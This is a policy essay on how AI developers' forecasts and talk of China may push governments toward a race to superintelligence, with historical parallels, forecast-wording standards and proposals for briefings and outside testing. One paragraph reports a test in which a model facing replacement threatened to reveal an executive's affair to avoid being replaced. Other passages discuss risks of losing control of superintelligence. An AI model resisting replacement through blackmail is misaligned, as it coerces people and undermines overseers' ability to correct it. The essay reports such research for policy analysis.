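Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also imply that racing is a bad idea. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

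One consequence is a risk of war. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to make its deterrent useless would have a reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first. If other countries had not noticed what superintelligence meant, they would have no such reason, but the racing country would also have no need to race. It could try to deceive them, but they could watch its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. They might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

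The winner would then have to control the AI it had built. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of its own country. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would probably be decisive only if the AI improved extremely quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Such fast improvement would leave very little time to work out how to control it. Even if control worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, and a coup might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

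Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

That low threshold depends on the official valuing a win alone at 2. If she valued it at 12, she would want to race whatever the rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. A developer can influence how much she values winning. She will probably value it highly if the developer tells her only how powerful the AI will be, and much less if it adds that nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

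This is the best argument that a complete warning would favour restraint, but Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which an official understands the danger and races anyway. She thinks there is a 10% chance that American superintelligence would escape control. But she sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome she considers equally bad, so she builds it. To change her mind, someone would have to persuade her either that the chance of losing control is above 20% or that the chance of China building it is below 10%. An American developer's warning about its own technology could raise her estimate of the chance of losing control far enough, if the evidence were bad enough, but it can't lower her estimate of the chance that China builds it.

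Inspections might make an agreement on superintelligence workable. Katzke and Futerman think they need not be perfect, because both sides would want the agreement to hold and a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They expect such a project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. That now looks wrong, since the organisations closest to superintelligence in 2026 are commercial developers. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are serving customers or improving the next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that cheaper or more dispersed training would make control harder, and they consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

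### A commission that had heard about the danger

At least one official body responded to the prospect of AGI by proposing a race. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress, and all twelve members approved the report. They wanted long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence priority rating to give the project first call on supplies.

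One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. AGI came up only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended the American programme. He also found basic mistakes, such as a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". These findings don't prove that China was not racing, and Lovely doesn't claim that they do, but the commissioners recommended a wartime effort without showing that it was.

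The commissioners had heard about the danger. In an interview with Axios (2025), a reporter asked how they had taken into account the concern that people could lose control of AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese one, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. He talked about who should own AGI and did not answer the question about controlling it.

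Kuiken had also told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them if it pulled ahead. It is sensible to allow for surprises, but if officials treat a lack of evidence as a reason to hurry, no intelligence report, however reassuring, could persuade them to slow down.

The commission published its recommendation in November 2024, almost four months before the developers wrote to the White House about the AI Action Plan, so those letters can't have caused it. Developers' earlier public statements may have contributed. Katzke and Futerman cite a July 2024 opinion article by Altman as one source of the view that democracies should build superintelligence first. Kuiken said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which anyone could have learned from the companies' announcements.

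### The date or the rival?

AI developers' statements to government in 2025 help separate the effect of predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon from the effect of talking about China, because the statements combined the two in different ways.

| | Anthropic's letter, March | Lehane's letter for OpenAI, March | Clark's testimony for Anthropic, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | None for AGI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
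| China | The US should remain "dominant over China" | China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | The US can win the race and must |
| Loss of control | One line, proposing a study of security and control for "highly agentic models" | Nothing | A test in which an AI model attempted blackmail |

Lehane showed that a company can encourage a race without forecasting anything. He put China's ambition for 2030 in the same sentence as America's approach to AGI, which gave officials a deadline without saying when AGI would arrive. He also used China to support several requests. If Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not use copyrighted work, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also wrote that if the United States was slow to build infrastructure, hundreds of billions of dollars would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

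The 2030 goal presumably comes from a plan that China's government published in 2017. Lovely quotes the plan's aim of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" and its target of an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. He sees this as ordinary industrial ambition. An official who read Lehane's sentence quickly could easily think that China aimed to build AGI by 2030, which Lehane did not claim.

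Anthropic (2025) gave the government both a timeline for powerful AI and a rival, China. Its letter opened by supporting American "dominance and leadership" in AI, then said that powerful AI would be built during Trump's presidency and that the government should treat it as a critical national asset. An official would almost certainly conclude that the United States had about two years to secure something China also wanted. The letter's only line about controlling AI came at the end of a list of measures against theft.

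In June, Clark told Congress much more about the danger. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's testers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen this behavior outside such extreme experiments.

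Clark then concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China," even though he had just reported that American models did this too. An American victory would not remove the problem. He did ask for federal testing of such behaviour, which would be a start. But his first recommendation was to keep advanced chips from China, and his third was to get AI into federal agencies faster, especially the intelligence agencies. Although he had told the committee about AI's expected arrival date, power and dangers, a member could still have left thinking mainly that America had to win.

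Anthropic can reasonably argue that chip controls slow the rival down, and that a country with a longer lead can spend some of it on safety. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this. If the leader's advantage grows from 0.3 to 0.6 at an enmity of 1, its safety level also doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. But controls may also make the rival more hostile. If enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1 while the advantage grows from 0.3 to 0.6, the safety level stays at 0.6 despite the controls. The leader also has to want to use its lead for safety, which neither company promised in its letter.

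Hostility from China is a real concern, since its officials can read what American developers publish. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. To Chinese officials, a forecast of powerful AI by 2027 combined with a plan for military superiority would look much like a threat.

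A forecast of imminent AI doesn't have to come with a warning about a rival. When Kokotajlo gave senators his even odds for the end of 2028, he used the forecast to argue that companies should devote less computing power to AI research. His date was about as alarming as Clark's, but the obvious response to it was to slow down.

The comparison suggests that talk of China does more of the harm, but predicting that AGI will come soon also contributes. An official who believes that China is close behind has time to check that belief and to negotiate if she thinks AGI is fifteen years away. If she thinks it is eighteen months away, she may feel that she has time for neither.

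### The Einstein letter

The best-known warning of this kind is the letter that Albert Einstein drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard and sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. By most standards it was candid. Einstein thought a chain reaction in uranium would probably produce large amounts of power. In the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces, he called bombs "conceivable", though much less certain. As evidence about the rival, he reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

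Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb did not start a race straight away. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, more than two months passed before Roosevelt met the adviser who brought the letter. At first he was noncommittal and worried about the money. He changed his mind over breakfast the next day because he did not want Hitler to be the only one with an atomic bomb, and he set up a committee to study uranium. *Future Wars* puts the committee's research funds at $6,000.

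The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission from others. By early 1941 his committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. Wellerstein thinks that if nothing had changed after that, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. The pressure to build one came from Britain, where scientists on the MAUD Committee had worked out that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. They sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood. In late 1941 he won over Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, and by the end of 1942 the Manhattan Project was under way.

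Einstein's general alarm led to a committee and a little money, but the MAUD Committee's technical argument that the weapon was within reach led to a crash programme within about a year. A developer's detailed briefing on its own progress would resemble the MAUD report much more than Einstein's letter, so this history is less reassuring for developers than it first appears. However, Bush was also working in wartime, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so the report doesn't fully explain the crash programme.

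Germany, meanwhile, had dropped out. In June 1942 its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its nuclear physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) explains that the Germans thought this was too late to affect the war, and that they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The estimate was a good one, as the Americans bombed Hiroshima three years and two months later. So the Germans gave up because they expected a bomb to take about three years, at roughly the time the Americans were committing themselves to building one. The date mattered less than the resources each government thought it could spare and what it feared from the other.

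The scientists who had argued for the American bomb did not know this. The Bulletin article says they were right to argue for it in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. But the work continued after better information arrived. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, but few of his colleagues followed. By then the United States had a large programme with its own momentum and another enemy to use the bomb against.

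### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a US government panel warned in the Gaither Report that the Americans were falling behind. *Are you really in a race?*, drawing on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, reports that the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles perhaps as early as 1959, and almost certainly by 1961. John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the missile gap, as the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) recounts.

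In 1961 the intelligence agencies counted again. The Soviets had four missiles at a single site, and the Americans had about forty.

The people who raised the alarm were right that intercontinental missiles would work and change warfare, but they overestimated how many the Soviets were building. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning missiles out "like sausages", and the Americans believed him. The Army and the Navy doubted the estimates, but the Air Force, which stood to get many of the new missiles, prevailed. Ellsberg later realised that the Soviets could have built many more in those years but had chosen not to. The article estimates that the false alarm brought the build-up of such missiles forward by about five years, though this is only a plausible guess.

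AI developers are in a similar position. They know a lot about what their own models can do but rather little about what the Chinese government has decided. Clark did have some evidence about China, because Anthropic had tested two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model. On some measures relevant to national security, both were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. Those results are useful evidence about a company's product, but they don't show whether anyone in Beijing has ordered a rush to build superintelligence, just as the Soviet missile test in 1957 did not show how many missiles Khrushchev would build.

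Countries may find it even easier to misjudge a rival's abilities in AI. The Bulletin article cites the researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that a country might spend heavily to match an ability its rival never had. An exaggerated American forecast could therefore start a race even if the Americans meant it only for investors.

In its letter, Anthropic asked the government to make the study of adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority. This request gets less attention than the chip controls. Anthropic wanted it partly to support export controls, but the same work could also reveal that the rival was not racing, just as better intelligence ended the belief in a missile gap.

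Two famous mistakes don't show that most alarms are false. *Are you really in a race?* presents them as cautionary tales and acknowledges counterexamples. American analysts expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. An official who had learnt only from the missile gap would dismiss a threat like that too. The two mistakes do show that a claim about when a technology will arrive and a claim about what a rival is doing need separate evidence, and that clever people under pressure tend to treat them as one.

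### Would silence have prevented a race?

Silence from developers would help only if officials depended on their warnings to notice that AI matters, and by 2025 officials plainly did not. Lehane put at the top of his letter a line from Trump's executive order of 23 January, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America’s global dominance" in AI. The developers wrote in March, so they were adopting the president's language as much as supplying it. Altman had told Trump on a call shortly before the inauguration that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, and this may have had some influence, but the commission had proposed its Manhattan Project two months before that conversation.

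Rival governments don't need the letters either. They can buy access to the models, count the data centres, and read what the companies tell investors. Katzke and Futerman doubt that even a secret government project could stay hidden from China, and commercial developers are not trying to hide their work.

A private briefing could still make a small difference. The Americans already knew about fission, but the MAUD Committee changed their minds about how soon a bomb was possible. A developer that showed officials unpublished evidence of a very short timeline might have a similar effect, especially on those who already wanted to beat China. If it stayed silent, it might delay a government programme by some months. That delay could be worth something, but officials would probably learn as much from the company's next model.

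Events in 2026 suggest that a warning doesn't always make a government speed up AI development. After Mythos, Trump delayed signing the order on model reviews because he feared for the American lead over China, so the rivalry weakened the response to a danger that was visible without a forecast. In September, when several developers called for a slower pace, he signed voluntary commitments with them. He might have done so anyway, but their warning did not push him into a crash programme.

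Silence from developers would also hide much of the evidence that might make a government hesitate, such as failed safety tests and researchers' doubts about whether they can control the next model. That evidence stays inside the companies until someone there decides to share it. Officials would still see from spending, products and test scores that AI is becoming powerful.

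## What should a briefing contain, and should it be public?

A developer can tell officials in about two pages when it expects transformative AI, why it thinks so and how it might be wrong. Deciding who else should see those pages is harder, because other readers include competitors, investors and the people whose jobs the AI might replace.

### What goes on the two pages

A forecast should start with an event that outsiders could agree had happened. Jack Clark came close in May 2026 when he gave a chance of 60% or more, according to Axios, that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That was a great improvement on his June 2025 testimony, which had five dates and no probability. But if a person approves the computing budget and decides when training stops, people will argue about whether the model "fully" trained its successor. Clark could prevent that argument by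 listing the decisions people may still make and naming someone outside Anthropic to judge.

Clark would also need to give probabilities for later dates, because the remaining 40% could fall mostly in 2029 or after 2040.

The evidence should include the best case against the forecast. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, the think tank that assessed the employees' letter on pacing, does this well for automated AI research. Some of its evidence points to rapid automation. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. METR's simple forecasting model predicts that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Other evidence is less clear. As of August, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a recent speed-up in AI's abilities, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks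 did not. Skills that AI learns on problems with checkable answers also may not carry over to messier work. METR has since strengthened the case for a speed-up by estimating that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so each piece of evidence needs a date.

Officials should also see whether the company's plans fit its forecast. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, pointed out in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that Anthropic had no plan to reach the security AGI would require by 2026, the year Amodei had named. An official would want to know whether the company had an unpublished plan, did not fully believe the date, or believed it and was unprepared.

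The most valuable part of the briefing would be the company's own measurements of how far AI speeds up its research. The Institute for Progress has a long list of candidates. Three of them would be especially hard for outsiders to guess:

- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed;
- how often a person reviews or corrects the AI's work, for each type of task;
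- how much better the company's best internal model is than the one it sells.

A yearly report would be too slow, given how much the share of Anthropic's research that AI did unaided rose between March and August 2026. Even Anthropic could miss a change like that. It warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards (quoted in Carpenter, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, 2026).

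Staff disagreement matters, and an average can hide it. If a developer reports a 50% chance, nearly everyone there may think the odds are about even, or half the staff may say 10% and the other half 90%. In the second case, the two groups probably disagree about something specific, such as whether AI can learn to choose good experiments. The official should ask what they disagree about and when they expect to find out which group is right.

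The company should state its financial interest as a dollar amount. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned in mid-November to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A plain disclosure would be "We hope to raise about $60 billion, and investors may pay more if they believe this forecast." The company should also say which of its requests to the government it would still make if it expected powerful AI in 2040.

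Finally, the company should state in the briefing what would change its mind and when it will next update the forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast to the Senate was out of date within six weeks, so a quarterly update seems about right, with an earlier one if any probability moves by more than ten points. Each update should print the old figures beside the new ones so that changes are easy to see. Readers had to compare two of Amodei's essays to learn that his earliest date had slipped by a year.

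### Putting odds into words

Intelligence agencies have struggled with vague forecasts for much longer than AI developers have. In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that approved the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

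Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied a few phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible", "could", "may" and "might" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were not to strengthen "possible" with adjectives, which ruled out "serious possibility". Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary.

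US intelligence agencies now have a standard scale for expressing likelihood, at least on paper. ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out seven bands. "Likely" or "probable" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which is how good the analyst thinks the basis for that judgement is. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

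By these standards, the developers' statements told officials rather little.

| Statement | What a reader trained on these rules could conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's letter, March 2025: powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | It is neither certain nor impossible. There are no odds. |
| Anthropic's web post, the same month: "we expect" it "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | It is probable, or about 63% to 87% in Kent's table. |
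| Lehane's letter for OpenAI, March 2025: the US AI sector "approaches" AGI | Nothing about odds or dates. |
| Altman to the Senate, May 2025: "confident" of AGI during Trump's term | Either AGI is likely or Altman trusts his evidence. He may have meant both. |
| Amodei, January 2026: a "very strong chance" in the next few years | Probably something above 80%, by an unknown date. |

The first two rows are the most awkward, because an official who read both documents would have found no probability in one and a probability of about 75% in the other.

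Standard words don't fully solve the problem. "Probable" can mean 87% in Kent's table but no more than 80% in ICD 203. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports that a CIA survey of how people understood such terms found general agreement on "probable" and its close equivalents, but much disagreement on others. An experienced editor of intelligence assessments complains in The Cipher Brief that ICD 203 draws distinctions that are too fine, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The editor adds that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had handled used the framework. A developer can avoid most of these problems by printing a round number beside each word.

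Anthropic could have replaced the vague sentence in its letter with something like this:

> We think there is a roughly even chance (50%) that powerful AI, as defined in this letter, will exist by the end of June 2027. We think it very likely (90%) that it will exist by 20 January 2029. We have low confidence in both figures, because they depend on recent trends continuing. Several of our senior researchers put the 2027 figure below 20%. If AI cannot complete most two-week engineering tasks by June 2026, we will lower it to 15% or less. We will send new figures in September.

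Anthropic published none of these numbers. The 50% is Ryan Greenblatt's guess at what the company meant, 90% is about the lowest probability that could justify writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and the rest are invented. The passage, at about 90 words, would have told the White House that there was a one in ten chance that powerful AI would not be built before the next president took office. It would also have given officials a test to apply in the summer of 2026, and AI would almost certainly have failed it.

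This format should suit officials because they already expect it from their own analysts. Under ICD 203, analysts must describe a source's motives and possible bias, consider alternative explanations, flag significant disagreements, name developments that would change their judgement, and explain how that judgement differs from their previous one. They also may not avoid a difficult judgement just to avoid being wrong. Google did roughly this in March 2025 when it left its researchers' view of AGI out of its letter.

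### Who should see it

A company could give the two pages to officials in private, publish them, or write a full version for officials and a shorter one for everyone else.

| | Private | Public | Two versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade and security secrets | Safe unless officials leak them | The company has to leave them out | Only in the full version |
| Doubts about safety | Easier to admit | Lawyers and publicists will probably soften them | Easier to admit in the full version |
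| Who can check the claims | Almost nobody outside the room | Anyone, as far as the published evidence allows | Government testers, and anyone who reads the short version |
| Who finds out | Whoever the company invites, perhaps only the executive branch | Everyone, including rivals and investors | Congress too, if the rules require it |
| Can the company tell each audience something different? | Easily | Not without someone noticing | Only if nobody compares the versions |

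Keeping a briefing private has advantages. A researcher who isn't sure the company can control its next model will say so more readily in private than in a document that journalists and shareholders will read. The company can also explain which new method caused a jump in performance, information it would never publish.

But outsiders can't check a private statement later, including anything Altman said about AGI at his demonstration to officials in January 2025. Public warnings at least attract critics, whom officials don't hear from when they are shown a few slides in private. Anthropic told Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that it had always found it best to "socialize the concept", and after it published that warning, Scientific American reported on critics who were unconvinced.

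In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo makes the strongest case against relying on private briefings. He guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because publicity could provoke a backlash, speed up competitors or lead to a shutdown. In the meantime, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

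Kokotajlo thinks that telling the White House would not fix this and might make it worse. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it would be inclined to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety arguments, and would hesitate to call in many outside experts because each might leak. Other parts of the government probably could not stop the project without the president's approval. On this view, even a company with bad intentions would want to brief the president.

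Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that competitors would race about as hard as they could, and China would find out, either way. He now wants a company to publish the test scores of its best internal models once they pass a set level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models. He also wants the company to publish its argument that it is not endangering people, and to let its staff criticise that argument in public without asking permission. He admits that this would help some bad actors, and he is more confident in his diagnosis than in these remedies.

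One reader objected that such openness would speed up other American companies, which would otherwise learn less because they are probably worse at spying on secret projects than the Soviet Union was. Test results could show them which research direction works and help them raise money for it, and access to the models would let them train their own on the outputs. Another reader replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on already, while the public can dismiss it as hype because no credible source has confirmed it. This reader also thought a rule's effect on all companies mattered more than the disadvantage to one, and that the world loses little when rivals catch up if the leader would not use a longer lead to work on safety.

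The first reader was not entirely persuaded, and put the chance that public pressure would reduce the companies' spending on safety at 2% to 20%. A company under attack over jobs and lawsuits might spend its money on those instead. The reader still thought transparency would probably increase safety spending overall.

These objections are stronger against opening up models than against publishing forecasts. A forecast such as "we think there is a 50% chance by June 2027" doesn't help a rival train a model. A rival would learn a little more from a measurement, such as the share of experiments that AI designs, because it shows that the approach works. Only the methods would let a rival catch up quickly, and officials rarely need those.

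That suggests the full and public versions should use the same milestone and report the same probabilities, staff disagreement and financial interests. The full version would add the methods, the raw data and any security weaknesses. The public version could round its numbers as long as their meaning didn't change. A tester with both versions could catch differences like the one between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its speed-up from AI in August 2026.

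The full version should also go to the leaders of both parties on the relevant congressional committees. This would raise the risk of leaks somewhat, but Kokotajlo's objection stands unless they receive it.

### What a company selling shares may say

A company preparing to list its shares has another reason to avoid public forecasts, because American securities law makes them risky, though it doesn't forbid them. Before a listing, regulators may treat a company's optimistic public statements as an illegal attempt to sell shares outside the official prospectus. Rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2005 protect such a company when it continues to release its usual factual information, but they don't cover forecasts. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from a 1995 law that protects listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong.

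These rules are a poor excuse for keeping a forecast from the government, because a private briefing for officials is not an attempt to sell shares. The officials learn something that could move the share price, but a 2012 law confirms that members of Congress and federal employees may not trade on what they learn in their jobs.

The rules also did not stop Anthropic from speaking publicly. It submitted a draft of its filing confidentially on 1 June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Three days later it published the warning about AI that builds its own successors. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing in November, while the offering was under way.

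In the filing, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that it may become worse at measuring whether they are behaving as intended. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that the models' abilities may advance faster than the company's safety measures.

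Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), who read it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger considerably compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Both can be right, because few companies warn investors about human extinction and Amodei's opinions are unusual for a chief executive. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, whereas the filing uses only the word "could", which has no odds attached in Kent's vocabulary.

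Securities law encourages this style. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out of its prospectus, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of, usually without a date or a probability. An official should therefore infer little from a danger being listed. She could learn more from the business plan. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, investors heard AI self-improvement described as a strategy, while officials had heard it described as a hazard. A briefing for either audience should cover both the strategy and the hazard.

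Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company materially affects. Anthropic therefore can't claim that it owes candour only to its shareholders.

### Proposals for regular reports

Several groups want developers to report regularly, though few ask for a timeline. In 2025 Transformer collected experts' requests for more openness. The experts wanted companies to publish forecasts and survey data along with test results, and to project their risks over the coming months and years. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, partly because a company is less likely to deceive people if its employees can safely expose it. One reader of the article, tired of hearing that "we need transparency," asked how to get it without leaking secrets or driving development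 underground.

The Institute for Progress has given the fullest answer to what a briefing should contain. It proposes five groups of disclosures: general measures of AI progress, AI's ability to do AI research, each company's own use of AI in research, how the company manages the risks and any incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. The third group covers researchers' own impressions, which could easily include their timelines.

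The institute generally prefers public disclosure. It argues that leading companies in America and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already, so publishing them would change little. Facts about a particular company are more sensitive, but the institute thinks the public interest in them outweighs the commercial harm. It makes an exception for some recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet understand.

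It would not make most of this a legal requirement. Companies would publish their research measurements voluntarily, under pressure from their employees and industry bodies. Congress would require companies to disclose only how they manage risks, what has gone wrong and how their models should behave. This limits the burden on companies, but it also lets the company with the most alarming measurements withhold them.

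Bills already before Congress have the same gap. As the institute describes them, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers to public safety. None of these provisions would require a company to say when it expects to reach a milestone, so under them an official would hear about a model that speeds up research only once it existed.

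Winter and Bullock give a reason to pass such laws early in *Radical Optionality*. They accept that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or how best to govern it. But if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to start building the capacity to collect and protect this information, they will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock think the cost would fall on taxpayers and barely burden the companies. A timeline suits this approach because a company that already has one can write it down in a few hours.

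OpenAI has proposed something close to separate government and public versions, with an outside check. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) suggests that developers share measurements of AI's role in improving AI with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements and send CAISI their findings. The public would get reports with security and trade secrets removed. The checks would be compulsory for the most advanced developers, so the proposal goes much further than the voluntary partnership OpenAI offered in its letter of March 2025. But OpenAI still wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and its proposal would not let CAISI block a release. The proposal also contains little about forecasts.

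### What an outside tester would add

In Transformer's article, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". A government tester could take over much of the evaluation, though some parts of a briefing would be easier to check than others.

Research measurements are the easiest to check. Suppose a company reports that AI does 26% of its research tasks with only high-level supervision. CAISI could pick 200 tasks at random from the company's records and look at how the work was done. If the figure is right, about 52 should qualify, and the number should fall between 40 and 64 about 95% of the time. If 80 qualified, the true share would be nearer 40%, and the company would need to explain the difference. A handful of specialists could do this every quarter. They would need the full records and a fixed definition of a task, because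 a company could change its percentage by splitting large tasks into small ones.

A tester that used the same definition everywhere could also compare companies. Today an official can't tell whether 26% at Anthropic is more or less than what OpenAI would report. The tester could also run the same tests on a company's internal and public models, so that officials would know how far the public models lag behind.

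It could also poll a company's researchers anonymously, without their managers choosing whose opinion to pass on. That would show officials whether a forecast was widely held or belonged mainly to the chief executive.

A tester cannot verify a predicted date in advance, but it could keep every forecast, record when the company changed it and score it when the deadline passed. Officials could then judge a company by its record on short-range forecasts instead of its reputation.

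CAISI would need more money and people to do all this. The Institute for Progress wants it to have at least $84 million a year, which is about 0.14% of what Anthropic hoped to raise from its share sale. It has also proposed a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside the companies. If the government doesn't provide these resources, the checks could become a formality. Under OpenAI's plan, for example, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish testing it in time.

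CAISI would have to rotate staff who work inside a company, because they might adopt its views or hope for a job there. The institute wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, and OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Either arrangement would give officials better information than they have now. But if the staff's reports went only to those officials, the president's appointees would still decide whether anyone else learned that the forecast had changed.
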